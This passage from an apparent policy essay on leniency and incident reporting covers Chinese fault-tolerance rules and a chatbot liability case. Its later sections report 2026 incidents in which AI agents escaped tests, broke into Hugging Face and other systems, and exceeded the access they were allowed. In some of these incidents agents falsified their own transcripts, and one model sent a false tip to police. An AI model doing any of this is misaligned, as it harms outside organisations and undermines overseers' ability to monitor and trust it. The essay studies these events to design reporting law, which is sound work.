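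Parliament later extended leniency to cybersecurity violations more generally by amending the Cybersecurity Law. Since 1 January 2026, the reductions and waivers in the *Administrative Penalty Law* have applied to these violations (Huanqiu, 2026). The amendments also greatly increased fines. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that responsibility now extended to individual staff, which he expected to make them more diligent. It could also make them more afraid to admit mistakes to their managers.

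### The chatbot that promised compensation

Chinese courts have also begun to decide when an AI company is responsible for an error. In its 2026 work report, the Supreme People's Court said that courts had correctly understood the "margin for error" in technological innovation. *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) describes an unidentified case that the court gave as an example. A generative AI service had made an error, and the judges found no infringement because the developer "had exercised due diligence and caused no actual harm".

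The description closely matches a case from the Hangzhou Internet Court. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. After the user supplied information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to Zhejiang Legal News (2026).

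The user sued for 9,999 yuan. The court rejected the claim for damages and held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system has no legal personality and cannot act as the company's agent. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* explains that the judges treated the chatbot's answer as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault and harm. According to Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, neither side appealed, so the case is closed.

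The developer met its duty of care mainly by using common industry techniques to make answers more accurate and by warning users that answers might be wrong, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The ruling is not a penalty waiver and does not give AI developers immunity from lawsuits. A developer that took too little care could still have to pay damages if someone suffered a loss.

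A rule of this kind should encourage developers to match the rest of the industry, but it gives them little legal reason to do better. Frakes and Jena found a similar pattern among American doctors, whose care improved when courts raised the standard they had to meet. If every AI company relies on the same inadequate technique, the rule could excuse them all because their measures are "common". A court can avoid this by asking what a reasonable developer would do instead of what developers usually do.

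The case also gives developers no reason to report errors, because the user already knew about this one and the developer did not have to disclose anything to win. The court emphasised the absence of actual harm, so the ruling is weak guidance on an error that injures someone. A judge might view the same level of care quite differently if the chatbot had given a fatal answer about medicine instead of getting a campus wrong.

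### Forgiveness that depends on luck

Several of the Chinese rules make leniency depend partly on the mistake's consequences. Suppose 100 officials each let a project start before a safety check, as Xie did, and 2% of such projects end in a serious accident. Only 98 of the officials can still hope for leniency, although all 100 took the same risk. Superiors who want officials to take fewer bad risks would be singling out two for bad luck and teaching the rest that they judged correctly.

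A defender of the rules could reply that punishing accidents still discourages dangerous decisions, because none of the 100 officials knows in advance who the unlucky two will be, so all have a reason to be careful. This is true if the punishment is large enough, but an official can lose only so much, while an accident can kill hundreds of people. Suppose a promotion is worth 3 points to an official and dismissal would take away 100. Skipping the check then brings a 98% chance of gaining 3 and a 2% chance of losing 100, for an average gain of 0.94, so the official skips it.

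Making leniency depend on the outcome also affects what people report. An official who has just had a serious accident has nothing to gain from the promise of leniency and may be tempted to make the accident look smaller. Companies have the same incentive because the first-violation waiver applies only when the harm is slight, so a manager who can describe an injury as minor may save the company a fine. This could lead to more reports of small failures and fewer accurate reports of large ones.

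Like the FAA and EPA, China excludes serious events from leniency. In aviation, regulators lose little information this way, because a crew can hardly hide a crash. They lose more when an organisation controls most of the evidence, as it may after a data leak or a contaminated batch of medicine. The cybersecurity rules handle this better than the other Chinese texts because they offer leniency even for the most serious incidents, although the regulator also wants the operator to have reduced the harm effectively.

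Defenders can also point to benefits. Counting recovered losses in an official's favor gives the official a reason to repair the damage after a mistake, when there may still be time to prevent something worse. Consequences are also some evidence of carelessness, since careless people have more accidents. And a government that forgave an official after a deadly fire might lose public support for fault tolerance. Reynard defended the narrower American waiver on similar political grounds.

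These are good reasons to consider consequences when deciding how much an official should repair or compensate, but weaker reasons to treat a good outcome as proof of a good decision. Xie's commission could have asked what was known in June 2023 about the missing indicators, and whether starting the first phase would make a later problem harder to fix. Neither answer would have depended on whether the company eventually produced its documents.

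### Leniency beside lifetime accountability

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, made officials accountable for life for their decisions on government investment. Caixin's *China Imposes Lifetime Accountability for Officials' Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that the aim was to curb local debt and use capital more efficiently. Officials who hear about fault tolerance and, soon after, lifetime accountability may still decide that it is safest to do nothing.

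China's policies of fault tolerance and lifelong accountability for officials developed together. *Make Taking Responsibility the Norm* (Xi, 2026), a collection of the president's speeches on responsibility, includes one from June 2013, five years before the central guidance on fault tolerance. In it, he complained that some officials made decisions on a whim, pushed ahead recklessly and left a mess behind, but were promoted anyway. He demanded that they be held accountable for life.

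The Party considers lifetime accountability and fault tolerance compatible. In the 2018 interview, the Organization Department's representative called strictness and care two sides of the same coin. On this view, lifetime accountability deals with people who gamble with public money, while fault tolerance protects those who made a reasonable decision that went wrong. Officials who kept good records and followed the procedure should therefore be safe from punishment.

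Economic theory gives the Party some support, because leniency for reporting works only if hidden failures are punished severely. But this argument applies only when the official has something to reveal. A new railway station or industrial park is already public, as is the name of the official who approved it. A harsher penalty can discourage officials from approving such projects, but it cannot reveal a decision that is already known.

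Lifetime accountability also makes the dependence on outcomes worse. An investment with a 3% chance each year of failing visibly has a 14% chance of failing within five years and a 60% chance within 30. The official's decision doesn't get worse over that time, but it has more chances to look bad. Anyone investigating it in 2056 will also judge it with hindsight.

The Diplomat compares the officials' position to Catch-22, because inaction has also become a reason to fall out of favour. It doubts that more rules can cure a fear of breaking rules. That is probably too pessimistic about rules in general, since airline pilots responded to a written promise once they trusted the agency that received their reports. The Chinese promise is harder to trust because many of its terms require judgement, and the discipline bodies that decide whether to forgive officials also punish them. Officials would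 have firmer protection if they received a written decision before the project started, and later investigators had to respect it unless they found fraud or concealment.

### What the official figures count

Chinese authorities publish figures on how often they grant leniency. According to Cang, Hangzhou handled 43 fault-tolerance matters between January and October 2024, and excused 89 people or reduced their punishment. Jiang'an, a district of Wuhan, did the same for five officials over the same period. The Yangtze Delta figures are for waived fines.

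None of these numbers measures accidents, product safety or incident reporting. They also do not show how reliable the promise of leniency is, because they leave out how many honest mistakes were examined. If Hangzhou's disciplinary bodies excused 89 out of 100, officials could reasonably expect leniency, but not if they excused 89 out of 2,000. A rise in the number of excused officials would be as ambiguous as a rise in the number of reports, since it could reflect more tolerance or more mistakes.

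Some local governments adopted fault-tolerance rules before the central guidance of 2018 and others waited for it, so researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare changes in workplace deaths or building defects between the two groups. The early adopters may have been the places where officials were most reluctant to act, or those whose leaders were keenest on reform, and either could bias the result. Researchers would also need accident records that did not come from officials whose careers depended on them.

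Company waivers are easier to study in principle. Inspectors could test randomly chosen products in the Yangtze Delta and in similar provinces, before and after the common rules took effect in 2023. If failures rose faster in the Delta, that would suggest moral hazard. The comparison would measure only the effect of clearer and perhaps more generous local standards, because the national waiver already applied everywhere by then.

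Outsiders sometimes discover cybersecurity incidents without the operator's help, for example when criminals offer stolen data for sale. Researchers could check what share of those incidents the operators had already reported, and whether that share rose after November 2025. An increase would be better evidence of candour than a higher number of reports. To separate the effect of leniency from that of the new duty to report, researchers would also need to know how often the regulator had waived a penalty.

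## What AI companies have disclosed and what followed

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems or misused their websites, mostly while the companies were testing the models. US law seldom required the companies to report this, and they could not claim a waiver like the FAA's if they did. These disclosures therefore give some idea of what frontier AI developers report without leniency, and what they risk by reporting it.

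| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system | January | Anthropic, by 9 September |
| A Claude model submitted 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, to the State Department on 8 October |
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | Anthropic, to the police on 7 October |
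| Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of a British government test | By early August | The UK AI Security Institute on 4 August |

### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced a serious breach and said an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had conducted the whole attack. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model and had escaped from an internal test. Reporting such an incident was not mandatory in the United States, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

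Of the roughly 1,200 agents involved, 700 joined the attack. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, a legal commentary, adds that some agents falsified their own transcripts, the records of what they had done. Companies rely on transcripts to find out how their models behaved, so falsified transcripts could leave even a candid company with nothing to report.

OpenAI also reported the breach to the AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, its agents breached an Australian government health portal, and the company has not said whether it told the AI Office.

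LawAI suggests that OpenAI may have kept quiet partly because it is unclear which incidents EU law covers. The economic models offer another explanation. Hugging Face made its breach public, so OpenAI could not have kept it from the AI Office. The other two incidents came to light later. Three incidents at one company are too few to show which explanation is right.

A prompt report on RubyGems would have reached regulators about two months before the Hugging Face breach. It might have led OpenAI to isolate its agents better, much as United's warning about the approach to Dulles could have helped TWA. But a promise of leniency could have produced that report only if OpenAI knew in May what its agents had done.

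### OpenAI's August pause

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools were designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they had to pause the training run or test, so the activity could continue for up to an hour after the tools detected it.

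Monitoring is less reliable if a model can hide its intentions. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, does not always reflect its real goals. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in that reasoning.

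OpenAI's two-week pause in training is evidence of care, because stopping is expensive for a company with close competitors and no regulator appears to have ordered it. OpenAI evidently had its own reasons to prevent another breach, as a firm does in the worked example when a failure would destroy its equipment. However, the description of the new safeguards comes from OpenAI itself.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

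On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search and so led to its disclosure.

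In one incident, a software package was online for about an hour and reached 15 real systems, which let Claude obtain and use a security company's credentials. In another, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the application was not part of the exercise. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organisations had noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic's disclosures were therefore more informative than OpenAI's account of a breach that the victim had already announced.

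To disclose quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. The company discovered this in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. An automated scan of 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

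A regulator that punished incomplete reports would have given Anthropic a reason to finish the wider search before telling anyone. China's cybersecurity rules avoid creating that incentive by letting operators report basic facts first and the rest later. The episode also shows the value of outside review, since Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was preparing to share its records.

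Anthropic then built a tool that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a human. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a check of recent tests, in which models had exploited various configuration errors but had not compromised any outside system.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, found the remaining case in the table. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because the institute published the number of runs, outsiders can calculate a failure rate for that test, about one in five, which they can't do from a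 company's list of incidents.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, who first heard of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

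Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Besides submitting forms, Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that should have required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

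The police said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, Fortune reported. Anthropic had notified the police 81 days after the tip. A White House task force later said that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. If the tip was one of those incidents, Anthropic took more than nine weeks to notice it and then between one and about two weeks to tell the police.

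Leniency for prompt reporting could directly shorten only the second period, and Anthropic would have met EPA's 21-day deadline if it had applied. To shorten the first, Anthropic would have had to search its records sooner, and a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to do that. The discoveries came from a review that began in July. In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents*, Sizov (2026) takes this as a sign that the company knew too little about what its software was doing at the time.

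Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It gave less detail about each case for the same reason. NASA's confidentiality protects the person who made the mistake, whereas Anthropic's protected the organisations affected. Either way, others who might face the same problem learn less.

### How the US government responded

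The State Department said that it had processed none of the 20 visa applications and that nobody had compromised its systems. But the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, called the conduct "unauthorized and fraudulent" and told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. The task force said this was "not optional" but did not specify a penalty for companies that failed to comply, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

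"Fraudulent" usually implies intent to deceive, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic meant to deceive the State Department. If the company's failure was honest, the question is whether its staff took reasonable care when they let a model act on real websites. The 19 applications in August are harder to excuse than the one in May, because by August Anthropic had already disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests.

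The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was already investigating.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer | The FTC opened an inquiry into AI companies |
| About 1 October | The FTC said publicly that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 9 October | Anthropic published its report on unintended actions |
| 14 October | The FTC sent civil subpoenas to both companies |
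| 26 October | The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives |

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* shows that the inquiry began before the October report, so it cannot have been a punishment for that report. It is not known whether the July disclosures prompted the inquiry. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On the same day, in a consumer case unrelated to the test incidents, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

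Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC had confirmed demands for testimony only at Anthropic, although it said that individuals at other AI companies had received them too.

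Neither company appears to have said publicly that enforcement or lawsuits have made it share less, though a company that was withholding information would be unlikely to say so. Anthropic still published its assessment of the British test on 23 October, nine days after the subpoenas, but the institute had already made that incident public.

The reporting arrangement has the same weakness as the FAA's failed 1975 programme. Andrew Ferguson, who helps lead the task force that demands immediate disclosure, also chairs the FTC, so a company that reports an incident is telling someone whose agency can investigate it. Reynard considered use immunity essential for pilots, but it would help AI companies less. A pilot's report may be the only record of his mistake, whereas the FTC can separately demand an AI company's transcripts and internal documents.

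### Why companies don't contribute to the AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of incidents, in 2018 because he wanted the AI industry to learn from its failures as aviation does. He expected companies and governments to collect incidents and share them with the database. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that, after eight years, this has not happened in the way he hoped.

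McGregor argues that liability makes the companies that best understand AI failures the most reluctant to document them. People who sue for damages must prove they were harmed, and an incident catalogue is a record of harm. If a company writes an honest account of a failure, opposing lawyers may be able to obtain it. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

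He offers no measurements, but Galasso and Luo found that lawyers respond to published device failures, which makes the argument plausible. The argument also fits what AI companies disclosed in 2026. They volunteered security failures, which came mostly from tests and had injured few people who might sue, whereas allegations that chatbots harmed their users have come out in lawsuits. This difference may also exist because computer security specialists have shared information about vulnerabilities for decades. McGregor advises governments to start by collecting AI security incidents, partly because that practice already exists.

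The University of Michigan's hospitals told patients about errors and received fewer claims afterwards. A hospital can investigate one patient's injury, apologise and make an offer. Doing the same would be much more expensive for an AI company whose product fails in the same way for thousands of users, so Michigan's experience may be only weak evidence that AI companies have less to fear from disclosure than they think.

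McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn those incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could make the company's own products safer, but a competitor with the same flaw would learn nothing from it. Regulators would see no rise in reports, even if harm fell.

### The incidents nobody has disclosed

Neither California nor the European Union appears to have published a count of the reports it has received under its AI law. According to LawAI, California provides only an annual aggregate to the public. Companies' own lists can't replace an official count. In September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, but readers cannot tell how many cases it had found in total.

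Of the three OpenAI incidents at Hugging Face, RubyGems and the Australian portal, the company reported either one or two to the AI Office. That fraction can't be used to estimate the share of all incidents that regulators hear about, because it counts only incidents that became public. It omits any that OpenAI kept to itself or reported in confidence.

Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Anthropic, for example, would have looked better in September if it had not searched again for incidents. Other frontier AI developers are absent from these cases, which could mean that they had fewer incidents, searched less thoroughly or did not disclose what they found.

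No one knows how many incidents remain undisclosed, but two independent searches of the same records could give a rough estimate. Suppose a company finds 20 incidents in its transcripts. An outside reviewer who has not seen the company's list finds 10, and five of them are on it. The company seems to have caught about half of all incidents, so the total is roughly

20 × 10 / 5 = 40

Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching and marking some animals and then checking how many of them turn up in a second catch. Anthropic's two searches weren't independent, because the company ran both and designed the second after learning what the first had missed. Even if an outside reviewer ran one of them, the estimate would probably be too low, since an incident that is hard to find in one search, such as one with a falsified transcript, is likely to be hard to find in the other.

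## How AI incident laws and proposals treat a first failure

The AI incident laws passed so far mostly punish companies for hiding a failure rather than for the failure itself. If a model causes a disaster in California, its developer owes no fine under the state's AI safety law as long as it followed its published safety plan, described the risks honestly and reported the disaster on time. A regulator therefore has few penalties to waive for a first failure. Developers face more risk from lawsuits and from investigations under other laws, such as those the FTC enforces. Only some of the proposals before legislators would change that.

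### What companies must report

Two sets of rules are already in force. *California SB 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. The EU's AI Act applies from 10^25 operations, and a Code of Practice sets out steps companies can take to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff by Kodama and Chen (2026), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, and that Meta declined and must show compliance in another way.

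New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois act's requirements for safety plans and audits don't begin until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives have detailed reporting rules. Republican Nathaniel Moran wrote the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. Trahan has since revised it, but the table uses the July text.

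| Law or bill | Usual deadline | Who receives the report | Can they use it to penalise the company? | Leniency for a first or good-faith failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | State Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No waiver, but the fine depends on severity |
| EU AI Act and Code | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Yes | Fines require intent or negligence |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | State authorities | Yes | Lower maximum fine for a first violation |
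| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Yes | Only for statements made reasonably and in good faith |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in | Yes | Only for statements made reasonably and in good faith |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Commerce Department | Only for breaking the reporting rules | Fines take account of good faith and earlier violations |

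California and Illinois require companies to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Both states define a reportable incident narrowly. They count a loss of control, or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if it results in death or injury. They also count harm from a catastrophic risk, which in Illinois means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Only this category requires neither injuries nor damage on a catastrophic scale, so most of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic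 disclosed in 2026 would probably have been reportable only if they fell into it.

The European list is broader because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies must report within five days even if nobody is injured. They have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, ten to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, they must send a final report that identifies the incident's root cause.

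### What happens to a company that reports

California and Illinois exempt incident reports from public records requests. Officials can still share them with legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, so a confidential report can reach an agency that wants to investigate. In the EU, the AI Office both receives incident reports and enforces the AI Act.

In California, a truthful report could also lead to a fine by showing that a company broke its own safety plan. SB 53 legally binds large developers, those with annual revenue above $500m, to the safety plans they publish. If a developer promised to isolate its test environments and then reports an escape from one, it gives the state evidence of a violation. But the maximum fine is $1m per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

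Good faith gives companies only limited protection. Illinois excuses a false or misleading statement about risk if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exception covers honest misjudgements in what a company says about its models, but not in how it runs them.

New York comes closest to favouring first offenders. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said that a first violation would bring a fine of up to $1m and later ones up to $3m. First violations are not exempt, and the lower limit applies to a company's first failure to report or first false statement, not its first accident. In Europe, the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. Ordinary negligence can be an honest failure, so a company can be fined even for its first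 one.

### Barring the use of reports as evidence

Moran's bill would give companies what Reynard called use immunity. Nobody could use a report, or material prepared solely for it, as evidence against the company that filed it. Governments could not use the information to regulate or take enforcement action against the company, except to deal with a danger or punish a breach of the reporting rules. The company would still be liable for the incident if someone could prove the case with information obtained independently.

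This protection is most useful when a company fears lawsuits more than fines. Suppose a model does $100m of damage to outsiders, who have a 50% chance of tracing it to the developer on their own. If a report would lead them to sue and win, reporting costs the developer $100m. Silence costs, on average,

0.5 × ($100m + the fine for not reporting)

The developer is better off reporting only if the fine for not reporting is at least $100m, a hundred times California's maximum. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows a fine of up to $1m for each day of a continuing violation, so the fine could reach $100m only after the developer had failed to report for 100 days.

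Under Moran's bill, a developer's report to the government would not help victims sue. The developer would have a 50% chance of paying them whether or not it reported, so even a small fine for silence would make reporting worthwhile. Its incentive to prevent the accident would be no weaker than if it had planned to stay silent. The drawback for victims is that the government could know who had harmed them while they did not.

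The bill could also cause disputes over what counts as independent information. The Commerce Department may share a report with law enforcement agencies, which must respect the same limits. If investigators then demanded the transcripts of the incident, the company could argue that they knew what to ask for only because of its report. Companies might therefore file reports about anything that could lead to a case, like the airline pilots whose employer gave them blank forms.

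The ban on using reports to "regulate" a company has a similar problem. If a report showed that a developer routinely ran dangerous tests with internet access, officials could respond to the danger, but it is unclear whether they could impose a lasting rule on that developer.

Some of the incidents legislators most want to hear about might not be reportable. The bill covers models that seek unauthorised access to systems or try to evade human oversight. It exempts behaviour that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, if the model isn't in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in production. A company could argue that the exemption covers a break-in during a hacking test, even one in which the model attacked a real company.

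A federal promise would not protect companies everywhere either. A developer might have to report the same incident to California and the EU's AI Office, and Congress cannot stop European officials from using what they receive. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule at least substantially equivalent to its own, but Moran's seven-day deadline may be too slow to qualify.

The July FRONTIER Act would keep reports confidential but would not limit enforcement. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the reports and could sue companies for violating the bill's transparency and reporting rules. This arrangement resembles the FAA's failed reporting programme of 1975 more than NASA's successful one, although AI companies, unlike pilots, would have to report. The bill would require more reports than the state laws do, because companies would have to report a loss of control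 even if it hurt nobody.

The Great American AI Act, a draft by Trahan and Obernolte, included a three-year restriction on state laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. It would let the government block dangerous models but has no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

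### Rewarding voluntary reports

Mandatory reporting misses incidents that fall outside the law's definitions. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports, modelled on existing schemes in cybersecurity. The government would collect and analyse the reports and share what it learned. Many companies would probably need a reward for taking part, since their reports would mostly help others.

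It is difficult to reward companies for reporting failures when there are few fines to reduce. A regulator could promise fewer inspections, which EPA gave in practice to factories that disclosed violations. It could also promise quicker decisions under a licensing scheme such as Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. But a report of a frightening near miss gives the regulator a reason to examine the company's next model more slowly.

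Rewarding developers for searching makes more sense. An AI regulator could reserve its most generous treatment for incidents that a developer found by searching its own transcripts on a published schedule, much as EPA gives an extra penalty reduction for systematic audits. This would address the slow detection that delayed Anthropic's report to the Philadelphia police, since the company took much longer to notice the false tip than to disclose it.

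Opponents of a voluntary approach doubt that companies will be candid unless they are forced to be. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that AI companies had "not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government. Audits would make rewards for reporting more effective, because a company that expects an auditor to find an incident has more reason to report it first.

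A separate proposal is a safe harbour for outside researchers, which would protect them from the consequences of testing a company's models. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create one for research on generative AI platforms.

### Limiting liability for catastrophes

The most generous proposal was the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026). It would have freed developers from liability for "critical harms" that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1bn of property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through conduct by the model that would be criminal if a human did it. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its risk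 assessments.

OpenAI said it supported the approach because it would reduce the risk of serious harm. A liability shield with conditions can do that in principle, because a company must meet the conditions to keep its protection. But once lawsuits are no longer a threat, the shield's effect on safety depends entirely on those conditions.

SB 3444's conditions for protection were weak. Developers would have written their own protocols, and their protection would not have depended on continuing to follow them after release. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plan. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Fortune that this was "a very weak requirement" for near-total protection. A developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice had probably already done most of what the bill required.

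The shield also covered more than honest failure. A grossly negligent developer could have kept its protection if it had never noticed the risk, because recklessness requires awareness. Unlike the FAA's waiver, the shield did not require the developer to report the failure.

Its strangest feature was the threshold. People seriously injured by a model could have sued the developer under ordinary law if there were 99 of them, but might have recovered nothing if there were 100. A developer facing $900m in claims would have had a financial interest in the damage passing $1bn. No company would plan a larger disaster for that reason, but once an accident is under way, the law should give the developer every incentive to limit the damage.

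The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444* (2026)). In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires companies to report incidents but does not include SB 3444's shield (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 similarly offered developers a conditional shield in return for publishing information about how they trained their models and what they designed them to do (VentureBeat (2025)).

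### Liability without proof of fault

Other proposals would make developers pay for harm even when the failure was honest. Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that the developer's system caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that this would move the risk from society to the companies that expect to profit.

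Strict liability can also encourage care that a court would not know to demand. Suppose a precaution costs $1m and cuts the chance of a $100m accident from 5% to 3%. If victims have to prove carelessness and can do so in only 15% of the accidents that careless developers cause, a developer that skips the precaution expects to pay 0.05 × 0.15 × $100m = $0.75m in damages. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips it. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $5m without the precaution and $4m with it, including the $1m for the precaution, so it takes the precaution.

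The main argument against strict liability is that it makes disclosure expensive. A company that must pay for every accident it admits to could realistically face the choice described earlier, between paying $100m and staying silent. Strict liability therefore works best with high penalties for concealment, or with some other way for victims to discover what happened. It may also do less for a new technology than for an old one, as Rogers found with medical devices.

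The planned SAFE AI Act would require incident reports, impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that a discussion draft of the bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would place government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators would make accidents harder to hide, which would reduce the conflict between liability and candour. But most of the measures would not begin for 18 months.

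Trahan's CLAIM Act, a separate proposal, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The EU withdrew its own proposal, the AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for European liability rules after the recent incidents, including rules for harm that happens during testing, before a product is on sale.

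### Little anonymity among a few companies

Supporters of protected reporting often cite aviation, but AI companies differ from pilots in ways that affect which kind of leniency would work.

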